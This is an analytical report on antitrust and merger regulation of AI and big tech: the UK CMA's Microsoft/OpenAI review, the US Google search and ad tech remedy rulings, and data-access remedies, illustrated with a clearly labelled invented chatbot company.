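The CMA acted because of events at OpenAI that November. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, after giving Microsoft less than an hour's warning. Microsoft hired Altman and offered jobs to every OpenAI employee, and most threatened to accept. Within days OpenAI had reinstated Altman and agreed to replace most of the board. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events, because OpenAI's own executives and staff had also put heavy pressure on the board. But it added that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support.

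This episode bears on safety as well as competition. The board's job was to hold OpenAI to its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, and the company's main investor and supplier helped reverse the board's most important decision. Under UK merger law, such an event counts only as evidence of who controls commercial policy.

Internal documents showed that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its control of computing power. This had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. During the review, OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used it.

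Other evidence pointed to OpenAI's independence from Microsoft. OpenAI had raised money from other investors and made a deal with Apple. In January 2025 Microsoft loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power, though not for OpenAI's API. The CMA concluded in March that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it.

The review took 15 months. The CMA says this was because no clear line separates the two levels of control, so it had to study how the partnership worked in practice, and the companies kept changing the partnership during the review. The CMA was also under little time pressure, because the 40-working-day limit on the first phase of a merger review runs only from the formal start. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) began by inviting comments before that start, and TechRadar's *UK regulator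 clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that the formal inquiry opened a day before the decision.

The delay may have affected the result. The CMA judged the partnership as it stood in March 2025 and gave particular weight to recent changes to it. A year earlier, when OpenAI depended on Microsoft for all its computing power, the decision would have been harder to predict.

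Under the CMA's Inflection and OpenAI decisions, Microsoft's influence over OpenAI helped bring the Inflection deal under review, but Microsoft had acquired that influence too long ago for the CMA to review it. Microsoft now holds a 27% stake in OpenAI. A stake of that size might normally give a new investor material influence, but Microsoft already had that influence, so the CMA could review the stake only if it gave Microsoft de facto control.

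### Too narrow, too broad or too soft

After the Mistral decision, MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* argued that the CMA's test could catch only a few of the cases in which a developer depends on a supplier, and might treat companies in the same sector unequally. The CMA considered computing power in the Mistral, Google and OpenAI cases, and found it to be a strong source of influence in OpenAI's. But the CMA examines one supplier at a time, and merger control has no way to address dependence on several suppliers combined. A developer that divides its purchases between Amazon and Google, for example, may depend heavily on the two together without depending on either alone.

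Business lawyers make the opposite complaint. Cleary Gottlieb's *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* says the tests are so open-ended that companies cannot predict whether the CMA will review a deal, and that the regulator has sometimes stretched them to cover deals with little connection to the UK.

In early 2026, the government proposed narrowing both the share of supply test and the material influence test. According to the law firm Wiggin, the CMA would have to measure shares by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity or number of workers. Website visits might still count as a quantity, but Microsoft would have had a stronger argument against using them. The government also proposed a fixed list of factors for material influence. The effect on AI partnerships would depend largely on whether that list included reliance on a supplier. The CMA welcomed the proposals as specific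 refinements and said that more sweeping changes were unnecessary.

Other critics think political pressure made the CMA more lenient. In January 2025 ministers replaced its chairman with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. After the OpenAI decision six weeks later, the campaign group Foxglove said that big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the CMA, TechRadar reported. A briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, *Consultation on proposals to improve merger regime*, describes how the CMA reformed its procedures in response to a government "steer" towards economic growth. Another law firm's briefing, Paul Weiss' *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*, says that CMA interventions fell sharply over the following year.

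The timing gives this criticism only limited support. The CMA issued four of its five AI decisions before Gurr arrived, and three of those four also found no reviewable merger. The change of chairman could have affected only the OpenAI decision, which has a plausible legal basis in the loosening of Microsoft's exclusive rights. Politics could still have influenced that decision, which by the CMA's own account involved a judgement with no bright line.

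Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said the OpenAI decision concerned jurisdiction and should not be read as a clean bill of health, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. The CMA also wrote in the decision that it was not finding the partnership free of competition concerns.

### Strategic market status

Britain's counterpart to the EU's Digital Markets Act, in force since January 2025, gives the CMA another way to regulate large technology companies. The CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity if the company has substantial and entrenched market power there and its position is strategically significant, without having to prove a merger or an abuse. It can then impose conduct remedies and, after a further investigation, stronger measures that could in principle include divestiture.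 This route suits AI developers' dependence on computing power better than merger control does, because the test is the supplier's position in the market rather than its influence over one developer.

The CMA completed an almost two-year investigation of cloud services in July 2025. DCD's *“Competition is not working well,” says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation* reported that Amazon and Microsoft would face investigations for strategic market status. In October 2026, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026), the CMA still said the two companies could do more to help customers switch clouds or use several at once. An opinion article in Computer Weekly, *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance*, had urged the CMA to obtain enforceable commitments, because large technology companies often find ways around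 regulators' instructions.

The CMA has gone further in a separate investigation of Microsoft's business software. Its *Proposed decision* (2026), published in October, would give Microsoft strategic market status for that software, and the consultation on the proposal has closed. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) lists the concerns as barriers to switching, product bundling, and the position of rivals to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In June, *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* (Adshead, 2026) reported that twenty-five organisations had supported a designation. One was the Open Cloud Coalition, whose members include Google.

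The CMA gave Google strategic market status for general search in October 2025. The designation covers AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. It does not cover the Gemini assistant, even though Google's Gemini models power both AI Mode and the assistant. The CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review. In January 2026 it proposed conduct rules for Google search, including one that would let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews.

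## Why two US judges declined to break up Google

Britain's CMA could bring Google's search engine under special regulation without proving that the company had broken the law. The US Justice Department did prove it, in two cases, and both times asked the judge to make Google sell part of its business. Judge Amit Mehta in Washington refused on 2 September 2025, and Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia refused exactly a year later.

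These two cases are the closest US courts have come to breaking up a frontier AI firm, though neither was mainly about AI. The plaintiffs in the first case originally wanted Google to sell its shares in Anthropic as well.

### The search monopoly

Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text adverts that appear with search results. Google paid Apple, Mozilla, Android phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default on their browsers and devices, under contracts that shut out rivals formally or in practice. It paid more than $26 billion in 2021. About half of all US searches went through defaults covered by the contracts, and another 20% went through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), in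 which Mehta decided the remedies, the contracts denied rivals the queries they needed to improve, discouraged investment in search and let Google raise its advertising prices. Google's share of US searches grew from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020.

### The sales the plaintiffs wanted

The Justice Department and the states asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome and Chromium, the open-source software on which Chrome and several other browsers run. Google would have needed the court's approval to release another browser during the judgment's term, possibly ten years. Chrome uses Google as its default search engine, and a new owner could have offered that position to another search company. The plaintiffs' economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that the sale would shift 7% of the market from Google to its rivals.

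They also wanted Google to sell Android, its operating system for phones, if competition had not substantially increased after five years. Google could have avoided the sale by showing that owning Android had not significantly contributed to the problem.

The first version of their proposal, in November 2024, went further. It would have barred Google from owning or acquiring any interest in a rival search company or a rival AI product that answers queries, so Google would have had to sell its stake in Anthropic.

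Anthropic objected in a court filing in February 2025. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), it argued that a forced sale would depress its market value and make it harder for the company to develop new products and keep up at the frontier. Anthropic said its much larger rivals would then gain market power, which was "the very injury to competition" that the plaintiffs wanted to cure. Tech Monitor reported that Anthropic named OpenAI and its partner Microsoft as the rivals likely to benefit.

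The plaintiffs dropped the demand in March 2025. They said evidence gathered since November showed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space".

Anthropic had an interest in this outcome, since Google was one of its main investors and suppliers, but its argument was plausible. Buyers offer less when they know an owner has to sell, and a low price for Google's block of shares could have made it harder for Anthropic to raise money from anyone else. The ban on new investments might have hurt it more, since most of Amazon and Google's money reached Anthropic after January 2025, and a ban would have cut off Google's part. The point about price is weaker now that Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market.

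Asianet Newsable reported that the plaintiffs still worried Google could use its capital to influence AI companies. In place of the sale, they proposed that Google give them 30 days' notice before investing in or partnering with a search rival or a company with a generative AI product. In 2025, companies generally had to report acquisitions only if they were worth at least $126.4 million. The proposed requirement had no minimum and included looser partnerships, so it would have applied to Google deals similar to Microsoft's unreported investment in OpenAI.

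Mehta refused to impose even this reporting duty. None of Google's illegal acts was an acquisition or a joint venture, so he considered the duty unrelated to the violation. The judge who approved the Microsoft decree in 2002 had rejected a broader reporting duty for the same reason. An authority that wants advance notice of AI partnerships will probably have to get the general reporting rules changed, because a judge is unlikely to add such a duty to a judgment about other conduct.

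### When a court may order a sale

The Sherman Act does not specify when a judge should break up a company. The test comes from earlier rulings, above all the 2001 appeal decision in the Microsoft case, and in Mehta's hands it had four parts:

1. The remedy must restore competition. The judge has to end the illegal conduct, deny the company what it gained from it, and leave no practice in place that is likely to produce another monopoly.
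2. The illegal conduct must have contributed enough to the monopoly. A forced sale requires "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the two than a milder remedy does.
3. Milder remedies must be inadequate. Courts are readier to order a sale when the company built its monopoly by buying other companies, since the sale then undoes the purchase.
4. The sale must fit the violation, and the judge has to consider how much it would hurt customers and other businesses.

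The second part was the most disputed. To hold Google liable, Mehta needed only to find that its contracts reasonably appeared capable of contributing significantly to its monopoly. Google argued that any remedy beyond a ban on those contracts required proof that it would have lost its monopoly without them.

Google had 89% of US searches in 2020. The contracts made little difference to its monopoly if it would have had 85% without them, but they explain most of it if it would have had only 50%. Nobody can determine what the market would have looked like without the contracts, and Google's own economist did not claim to know. Mehta therefore rejected Google's standard, which would reward a company for excluding its rivals early, before anyone could tell how good they might have become.

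He instead used a sliding scale, under which a more drastic remedy requires stronger evidence that illegal conduct, rather than a better product, kept the monopoly going. This is more workable than Google's standard, but it leaves the judge a lot of discretion because nobody has defined how much evidence is enough to justify ordering a sale.

### Chrome and Android

Mehta accepted that a court can order a company to sell a business it acquired lawfully, even if that business played no part in the violation. He also agreed that Chrome helped Google dominate search. But he found that the plaintiffs' case failed on the last three parts of the test.

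He thought there was strong evidence that the contracts had contributed to Google's dominance, because they had "frozen" the market for more than a decade. But Google had also hired good engineers, kept innovating and built the best search engine, while Microsoft had been slow to take mobile phones seriously. After two trials, he could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to its illegal conduct to justify a sale.

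Mehta partly acknowledged a weakness in this reasoning. A search engine improves by learning from what its users type and click. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, partly because of the illegal contracts, so some of the quality that counted in its favour resulted from the violation. A company that breaks the law for long enough may therefore improve its product and use that improvement to argue against a breakup.

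The plaintiffs had also not shown that conduct remedies would fail without the sale. The sale did not fit the violation well, because the illegal contracts were with other companies, whereas Google had built Chrome itself, and nobody had alleged that Google broke the law by making its own search engine the default there. The case also concerned only the US market, but more than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States.

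Mehta also doubted that a separate Chrome would work properly. Chrome relies on Google's systems to sign users in, store their data, protect them from attacks and warn them about dangerous websites. Parisa Tabriz, the Google executive in charge of Chrome, testified that a buyer would get at best "a shadow of current Chrome", with worse quality and security. Mehta called the sale "incredibly messy and highly risky".

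This part of the ruling is relevant to AI safety because Mehta treated a loss of security as a harm to consumers and counted it against the breakup. An AI developer could make a similar argument about the teams and systems that protect its models. The ruling may also give companies a reason to run all their products on shared systems, since the more systems a business shares with the rest of the company, the harder it is to sell. Google's Gemini models, which run on chips and data centres shared with its other products, might be at least as hard to separate as Chrome.

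The proposal on Android got less attention. The plaintiffs offered no evidence that a sale was feasible and none on how it would affect competition, and Chipty agreed that the proposal "seemed to go too far". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief, in Google Search Antitrust* (2025) notes that Mehta's other reasons for rejecting it were much the same as for Chrome.

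### What generative AI changed

No witness at the 2023 trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the April 2025 hearing on remedies did. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots instead. OpenAI estimated that in December 2024 ChatGPT had about 85% of the US chatbot market and Google's Gemini had 7%.

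Other evidence suggested that Google's position in search was still secure. Its AI-written summaries had increased its US searches by 1.5 to 2%. Microsoft had added AI to its search engine, Bing, without winning a new default position or, as far as Mehta knew, any market share. Neeva, a start-up that built a search engine on AI, had closed because it could not reach enough users. Mehta concluded that AI had improved search but had "not yet fundamentally altered market dynamics".

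Mehta did not mention AI in his reasons for refusing to order the sale of Chrome. AI had a clearer effect on his decision about Google's payments. The plaintiffs wanted to ban nearly all payments for search defaults, including those under contracts that were no longer exclusive. Chipty estimated that this conduct remedy could shift 31% of the market to rivals, more than four times as much as the sale of Chrome. Mehta found the estimate too speculative, but he agreed that a ban might help to open the market.

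Judge Amit Mehta refused to ban Google's payments for default placement mainly because a ban could harm the companies that Google pays. Mozilla testified that it might go out of business. Apple and others might keep Google as the default anyway, because their customers preferred it, and Google would then save billions of dollars. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 alone.

AI made Mehta more willing to risk letting the payments continue. Investors had once avoided search as hopeless, but now they were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI products that might compete with it. Google's new rivals were better placed to outbid it than any search company had been for decades, except perhaps Microsoft. Mehta said he might reconsider banning the payments if competition did not recover.

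The plaintiffs have a fair complaint. Mehta refused the sale partly because they had not shown that conduct remedies would be inadequate, and then refused to ban payments, the conduct remedy that their economist, Chipty, expected to achieve the most. Chipty had testified that continued payments would preserve the status quo even if the exclusive contracts ended.

Mehta also widened the remedies he did order because of AI. His ban on exclusive contracts covers the Gemini app, and AI developers such as OpenAI can qualify for access to some of Google's search data. He did not want Google to take over the AI market with the same kind of contracts it had used in search.

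But Mehta would not stop Google from using Chrome and Android to promote Gemini. He had never found this kind of self-preference illegal, and he pointed out that Google's competitors do the same. Meta offers its AI through WhatsApp and Instagram, xAI offers Grok through the social network X, and Microsoft has built Copilot into its browser. Mehta saw this integration as normal competition, while advocates of separation see it as the problem. Comparing Google with these competitors is not quite fair, since xAI has no monopoly in search, and a practice that is harmless when a small company adopts it can exclude rivals when a dominant one does.

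People still disagree about whether AI will do what Mehta hoped. Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that Google is instead extending its dominance. Fifteen months is a short time to judge by, but the search judgment is meant to last only six years.

### The advertising exchange

The second case concerned the software that websites use to sell display adverts, such as banners. A website manages its advertising space with a program called an ad server, and Google's is DFP. An ad exchange then holds an auction among advertisers each time somebody loads the page, and Google's is AdX. Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products together, as the Department of Justice (2025) states in its proposed judgment. Google had also used dozens of policies to tilt the auctions in its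 favour, according to Montoya.

The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that decides the final auction in DFP, and sell the rest of DFP later if necessary. The Department of Justice argued that an order to stop specific practices would rely on Google to change habits it had followed for a decade, while a sale would remove its ability and incentive to favour itself.

Brinkema rejected all three proposals in a two-page order, as PPC Land reported, and the court unsealed her full opinion about two weeks later. By Montoya's account, she had several reasons:

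- A breakup would be too complex, and conduct remedies could do the same job.
- Courts do not order sales to remedy illegal tying, as Google had argued.
- The purpose of a sale is not to make certain that a monopolist has no incentive to break the law again.
- The plaintiffs had not found a buyer.
- AI might "threaten the stability and growth" of display advertising on the open web.

The point about a buyer was hard for the plaintiffs to answer. Companies testified that they were interested in AdX but could not commit to buying it before examining the business, which is normal for a large acquisition. According to Digiday, Brinkema also observed at trial that an obvious buyer like Microsoft would face its own antitrust review.

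Timing worried her too. She said at closing arguments that conduct remedies could start during an appeal, but a sale probably could not, as reported in Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire*. The market was changing so fast that nobody could confidently describe it three to five years ahead. This is a strong practical argument, because a breakup that takes effect in 2030 does little for a website losing money now.

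AI is a weaker reason against a breakup in the ad tech case than in the search case. A chatbot can replace a Google search but not an ad exchange, although it may leave the exchange with less to sell if fewer people visit websites. Google could still have a monopoly if the market shrank, and its customers would be no better off. But uncertainty about AI's effects might have deterred buyers for the exchange or lowered its sale price.

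Brinkema's order requires Google to make AdX and DFP work with competing products. AdX must submit real-time bids to rival ad servers, and both products must connect to Prebid, a free, open-source system for running such auctions. AdWords, the tool through which many advertisers buy space, may no longer favour AdX. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will check compliance. The order will last six years, though the plaintiffs asked for fifteen. Montoya writes that Brinkema rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation.

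The plaintiffs had a better case for a sale here than in the search case, at least on paper:

| | Search | Advertising technology |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal conduct | Exclusive contracts for default positions | Monopolising two markets and tying the products together |
| Main sale sought | Chrome | AdX |
| Part played by that business in the violation | None alleged | Central |
| Later sale sought | Android | The rest of DFP |
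| Main objections to a sale | Weak causal link, poor fit, technical risk | Complexity, no buyer, adequate conduct remedies |
| Length requested and ordered | Up to 10 years; 6 years | 15 years; 6 years |

Mehta's objection that Chrome had little to do with the violation could not apply to AdX, which was one of the two products Google had illegally tied together. Google had also acquired both products when it bought DoubleClick in 2008, though Brinkema did not find that purchase illegal. She still declined to order a sale, so a close link between the business and the violation is not enough. Plaintiffs must also convince the judge that a sale is practical and that no milder remedy would work.

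According to Google's brief, even the plaintiffs' lead economist agreed, when Brinkema questioned him, that well-designed and well-enforced conduct remedies would make a sale unnecessary. The difficulty is enforcement. Montoya writes that Google had repeatedly replaced one unfair policy with another and had violated remedies that foreign authorities had imposed for the same practices, but that Brinkema gave this evidence little weight.

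Lawyers disagree about whether a remedy in a monopoly case should aim to end the monopoly itself or only the illegal conduct and its effects. Mehta did not decide the question. Brinkema held that ending the monopoly is a proper aim, according to the Department of Justice (2026). She still thought that conduct remedies could achieve it.

Asking for a breakup may have helped the plaintiffs even though they did not get one. The department says Google's executives repeatedly offered new concessions while testifying, and that Google added more after the trial, including a promise that AdWords would not discriminate in its bidding. In the search case, Google also made a concession five days before the remedies hearing, when it released Motorola, AT&T and Verizon from terms that might have stopped them from installing rival AI assistants. Google might have made these concessions anyway, since it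 also faced strict conduct remedies, but a company has more reason to make concessions when it could lose a whole business.

### Timidity or caution

Barry Lynn, who runs the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, accused Mehta of cowardice. The accusation is understandable, because Mehta found that Google had illegally protected one of the most profitable monopolies in the world for over a decade, yet let it keep its browser, its operating system and its right to pay for defaults. But he explained his reasons at length and rejected many of Google's arguments. These included its claim that a ban on exclusive contracts would be enough, which a judge who wanted to avoid a fight could have accepted.

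Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy specialist at Princeton University, put more of the blame on the enforcers, who he thought had built too thin a technical record. The search ruling gives this view some support. The plaintiffs offered no evidence that Google could feasibly sell Android, and the witnesses Mehta cited on Chrome's dependence on Google were a Google executive and an expert Google had hired. In the advertising case, Google said in its brief that the plaintiffs' own technical expert had admitted that Google's engineers understood the products better than he did.

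The same problem arose in the AT&T case, where the Defense Department relied on AT&T for the technical parts of a study opposing the breakup. It could be worse in AI, because few people outside the leading companies know how their models, chips and data centres work together. An agency seeking to separate Gemini from Google's cloud would need engineers who could explain, under cross-examination, how each business would run afterwards and who would keep it secure.

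Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Tom Wheeler, a former communications regulator, criticised the government for acting too late. The department sued over search in October 2020, when Google had already held its default search placements for more than ten years, and the decision on remedies came almost five years later. By then Google had a data advantage that no ban on future contracts could remove, and Chrome had become part of a much larger system. Earlier action might have required a less drastic remedy. But an agency that acts early has less evidence of harm, which also makes it difficult to act against AI partnerships now.

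The best defence of both judges is that courts are bad at predicting markets that change quickly. Mehta admitted he had no expertise in search engines or AI and that looking into the future was "not exactly a judge's forte". The Supreme Court has told judges to be cautious about remedies for this reason. A mistaken conduct remedy is also easier to correct than a mistaken breakup. Mehta can revisit the payment ban in a few years, but he could not easily return Chrome to Google if its new owner let it decline.

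The leading American treatise on antitrust law, which Mehta quotes, recommends resolving plausible doubts against the company that broke the law, since its conduct is the reason nobody knows how the market would have developed. Mehta followed this principle when he decided whether Google was liable, but when he considered a sale, he made the plaintiffs bear most of the uncertainty. Conduct remedies also depend on forecasts. A judge who orders Google to cooperate with rival ad servers for six years has to assume that ad servers will still matter in 2032 and that a committee can keep up with Google's engineers.

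The two rulings suggest that a monopoly case is an unpromising way to separate cloud computing from AI models. The plaintiffs would first have to prove a monopoly, which is difficult when several developers compete at the frontier. They would then have to show that illegal conduct caused enough of that monopoly to justify a breakup, that access or conduct remedies would fail, and that the cloud and AI businesses could operate separately. Shareholdings are a partial exception. Microsoft could sell its 27% stake in OpenAI without moving any servers, so the technical objections to selling Chrome would not apply, although Anthropic's objection about funding might.

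Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported that the Justice Department praised Brinkema's ruling but left room to appeal her refusal to order a breakup. Some members of Congress announced plans for legislation in response to Mehta's decision. One model is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, introduced in two earlier Congresses, which would have banned several forms of self-preference by the largest platforms. Its opponents argued that it would make it harder for the platforms to protect users' security and privacy, a concern Mehta also had about a sale of Chrome.

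## Access orders in place of a breakup: Google search and WhatsApp

Judge Amit Mehta let Google keep Chrome and Android, but on 5 December 2025 he ordered it to change its distribution contracts and to supply rivals, including AI developers, with search data and search results. Six months later the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI chatbots back on to WhatsApp. Both orders contain access remedies, but Meta had five working days to comply, whereas Google had apparently not yet supplied any rival with data a year after the search judgment.

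### The parts of the search judgment

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) took effect on 3 February 2026 and runs for six years, though Judge Mehta can extend it or end it early. Its first part restricts Google's contracts. Google may still pay a phone maker, wireless carrier or browser developer to make its search engine or Gemini the default, but each contract can last at most a year. It may not withhold the Play Store, Android's main app store, from a phone maker that leaves out Google Search, Chrome or Gemini. It also may not pay anyone to keep a rival's search engine, browser or AI product off a device.

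Google also has to pay for each default separately. Apple, for example, could keep Google as the default in its Safari browser and choose another company's AI for Siri without losing the Safari payment.

The rest of the judgment mostly benefits Qualified Competitors, the firms certified to receive data and search results from Google.

| Part | What Google must do | Main limit | State in late 2026 |
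|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Stop tying and exclusivity | Payments for defaults may continue | In force |
| Web index | Supply basic facts about every page it indexes | No copies of the pages | Waiting for certification |
| User data | Supply the records behind two ranking models | As few as two releases | Waiting for certification and privacy safeguards |
| Search results | Answer rivals' queries for five years | 40% of a rival's US queries in the first year, then less | Waiting for certification |
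| Text adverts | Supply adverts for five years | US queries from people only | Waiting for certification |
| Technical Committee | Pay five experts and open its systems to them | Only the plaintiffs can enforce the judgment | At work, with some rules in dispute |

Google must give rivals the address of each page in its index, the dates when Google first saw and last visited the page, a spam score and the type of device the page suits. Rivals pay marginal cost, which is what it costs Google to provide one more copy of the data. They still have to fetch the pages themselves, but the data helps them find pages and decide which to skip.

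The user data show what people in the United States searched for and how they responded to the results. Mehta found good evidence that such data help search engines improve. Microsoft's Bing is the default search engine in the browser that comes with Windows, and the extra searches there have made it nearly as good as Google on desktop computers. But Bing gets searches continuously. The judgment guarantees only two releases of Google's data, which would help much less with recent events than with questions people ask every year.

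Google keeps its algorithms, ranking signals and finished language models, so rivals can learn which pages exist and what people search for, but not how Google ranks those pages. It also keeps its separate image and video indexes, though rivals can show some of that content in the results they buy. Mehta refused to make Google share advertising data because the plaintiffs had not shown how this would increase competition. The judgment gives nobody access to Google's chips or data centres.

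The Technical Committee supervises these orders. The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member, and those three choose two more. Members can interview Google's staff, inspect its documents and study its source code. A rival cannot sue Google for breaking the judgment, but it can complain to the committee. The committee may keep the rival's name secret, which partly eases the worry that start-ups will be afraid to complain.

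### A chatbot company applies for certification

Suppose that Heron, an invented American company, sells a chatbot that answers general questions and cites web pages. Heron can apply for access under the Google search judgment because the judgment covers AI products for which answering questions on a wide range of topics is a main function. The plaintiffs wanted to cover any product that used generative AI, but Judge Mehta thought this would include products unrelated to search, according to the opinion that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued with the judgment.

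To win certification, Heron has to convince the plaintiffs, who consult the committee, that it meets four conditions:

- It meets the data security standards that the committee recommends and the plaintiffs approve.
- It accepts regular security and privacy audits.
- It has a plan to invest and compete "in or with" the market for search or search adverts.
- It poses no risk to US national security.

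The words "or with" let Heron qualify by competing against search engines without running one. None of the conditions directly concerns the safety of Heron's chatbot, so a developer that protected data well but was careless with its own models could qualify.

Heron must also reapply every year. Google argued that a company might otherwise drop its plans to compete and simply resell Google's results under its own name. The plaintiffs called yearly applications red tape. Mehta sided with Google, though he expected established competitors such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no difficulty.

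Heron receives the index data within 30 days of certification. It can also sign a five-year licence under which Google answers some queries from Heron's users in real time. Google must offer Heron terms at least as good as other customers get, with the same speed and reliability. It may use Heron's queries to improve its own products only as far as its least permissive current contract allows.

In the table below, Heron's US queries start at 500 million a year and grow by 250 million each year. The judgment sets the cap for only the first year, so the percentages for later years are invented.

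| Year | Heron's US queries | Cap | Google may answer | Left for Heron or another supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500m | 40% | 200m | 300m |
| 2 | 750m | 30% | 225m | 525m |
| 3 | 1,000m | 20% | 200m | 800m |
| 4 | 1,250m | 10% | 125m | 1,125m |
| 5 | 1,500m | 5% | 75m | 1,425m |

By the fifth year, Heron has to answer nearly five times as many queries without Google's help as in the first. The falling cap gives it a reason to build its own index instead of depending on Google. There is no such cap on text adverts.

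Heron may not sell or pass on the datasets without permission. It may use them only to serve people through a search engine, search adverts or an AI product of the kind the judgment covers. Google may also apply its ordinary commercial restrictions on scraping or indexing the results.

These terms suit a search engine better than a chatbot. Google need not answer "synthetic" queries, a term the judgment does not define. A chatbot often turns one question into several searches of its own. If those searches count as synthetic, Heron may be unable to use Google for much of what it needs.

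Mehta also still has to decide what the cap is a percentage of. Some chatbot requests, such as writing a poem or fixing a spreadsheet, don't require a search. Suppose Heron gets 1 billion requests a year and 400 million of them need a search. A cap of 40% of all requests would let Google handle every search, while a cap of 40% of searches would let it handle only 160 million.

A third uncertainty concerns training. Heron could presumably train its model on the user data to improve its chatbot's answers, but the same model might also power a coding tool, which is not a permitted use. The standard licence for the data could settle this.

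### Ten months of preparation

The contract rules have applied since February 2026. Google said that month that it had fully complied with them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). By May the plaintiffs had obtained one of Google's recent contracts and were checking it.

The other parts have taken much longer. Mehta appointed the first three committee members on 21 January, but they did not fully start work until 30 March because the two sides were still negotiating the terms of the members' service, including confidentiality and legal protection. PYMNTS reported a dispute over how much work the members would do and how much Google would pay them. On 2 April the plaintiffs passed on the committee's request to interview a Google employee who knew about data security. A month later Google had identified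 someone but had not told the committee who.

In May nobody had yet written the certification procedures. The plaintiffs expected rivals to start receiving data and search results in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest.

By then a more awkward dispute had begun over the plan for competing with Google that each applicant has to submit. Google wanted its outside lawyers to be able to see these plans, and the Colorado group of states opposed this, as the Department of Justice told the court in a joint report. Google has a legitimate interest in challenging an unqualified applicant, but a start-up may hesitate to apply if its main competitor's lawyers can read its strategy. At a hearing in June, Mehta said that Google deserved more information about the committee, according to May (2026), in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*.

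In August the two sides were still negotiating legal protection for the committee's staff and limits on the jobs they could take afterward, the Department of Justice reported. In late October Google told Mehta that the government's proposed measures went beyond what he had ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The appeal had not stopped the preparations, but by early December neither the plaintiffs nor the committee had announced any certified companies.

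Rivals will probably get user data last. Once the plaintiffs decide on privacy safeguards, Google has up to six months to build them. If they decided in January 2027, rivals might not get the data until July, almost a year and a half after the judgment took effect.

This is slow given how fast chatbots change, but not far behind Mehta's schedule. He expected the committee to need about a year to get started, and he allowed for that when he set the judgment's six-year term. A five-year licence signed after early February 2027 would outlast the judgment, so the committee would not supervise the licence's final months unless Mehta extended the term.

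### Is generative AI part of the case?

Google has appealed against the monopoly ruling and the remedies. Its main argument, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), is that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". It also argues that AI companies should not benefit from the remedies because generative AI was not part of the markets it was found to have monopolised or the findings against it.

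In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), the US Department of Justice replied by pointing out that Google itself had proposed applying the contract rules to generative AI. AI companies face the same shortage of search data as other newcomers, and their chatbots may become serious competitors to Google Search. The government also relied on the Microsoft case, in which an appeals court upheld an order requiring Microsoft to disclose technical information to makers of server software, even though its refusal to do so had played no part in the finding against it.

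Google could answer that a duty to supply AI companies differs from a ban on excluding them, because the duty makes Google hand over something valuable rather than just give up an unfair advantage. But Microsoft also had to supply something in its case, so that precedent favours the government. Google argues that the Microsoft case is different because the products involved could help rival operating systems compete, whereas chatbots do not help other search engines. The government replies that chatbots can lead people to search engines and can also compete with Google directly.

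In another objection, Google compares compulsory sharing with "a literal breakup", which would require stronger proof that illegal conduct caused the monopoly. The government replies that Google will be paid and will keep its most valuable engineering work. It also cites a 2025 ruling in which another appeals court upheld an order giving rival app stores access to the Play Store's catalogue. If Google won on this point, plaintiffs in other cases might find an access remedy almost as hard to obtain as a breakup.

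Google also renews its argument, which Mehta rejected, that the plaintiffs had to show how the market would have looked without the illegal contracts. The government replies that the appeals court already turned down such a test in the Microsoft case.

### The proposed ban on payments

The government has appealed too. In the federal brief of 21 October, it asks the appeals court to set aside Mehta's refusal to ban payments for default placement, send that question back to him, and leave the rest of the judgment alone. It does not ask for a sale of Chrome, although some press reports suggest that it wants the court to order one. Fourteen states that sued with the Justice Department signed the brief. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that state enforcers also want a ban. They argue that without one, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults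 with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

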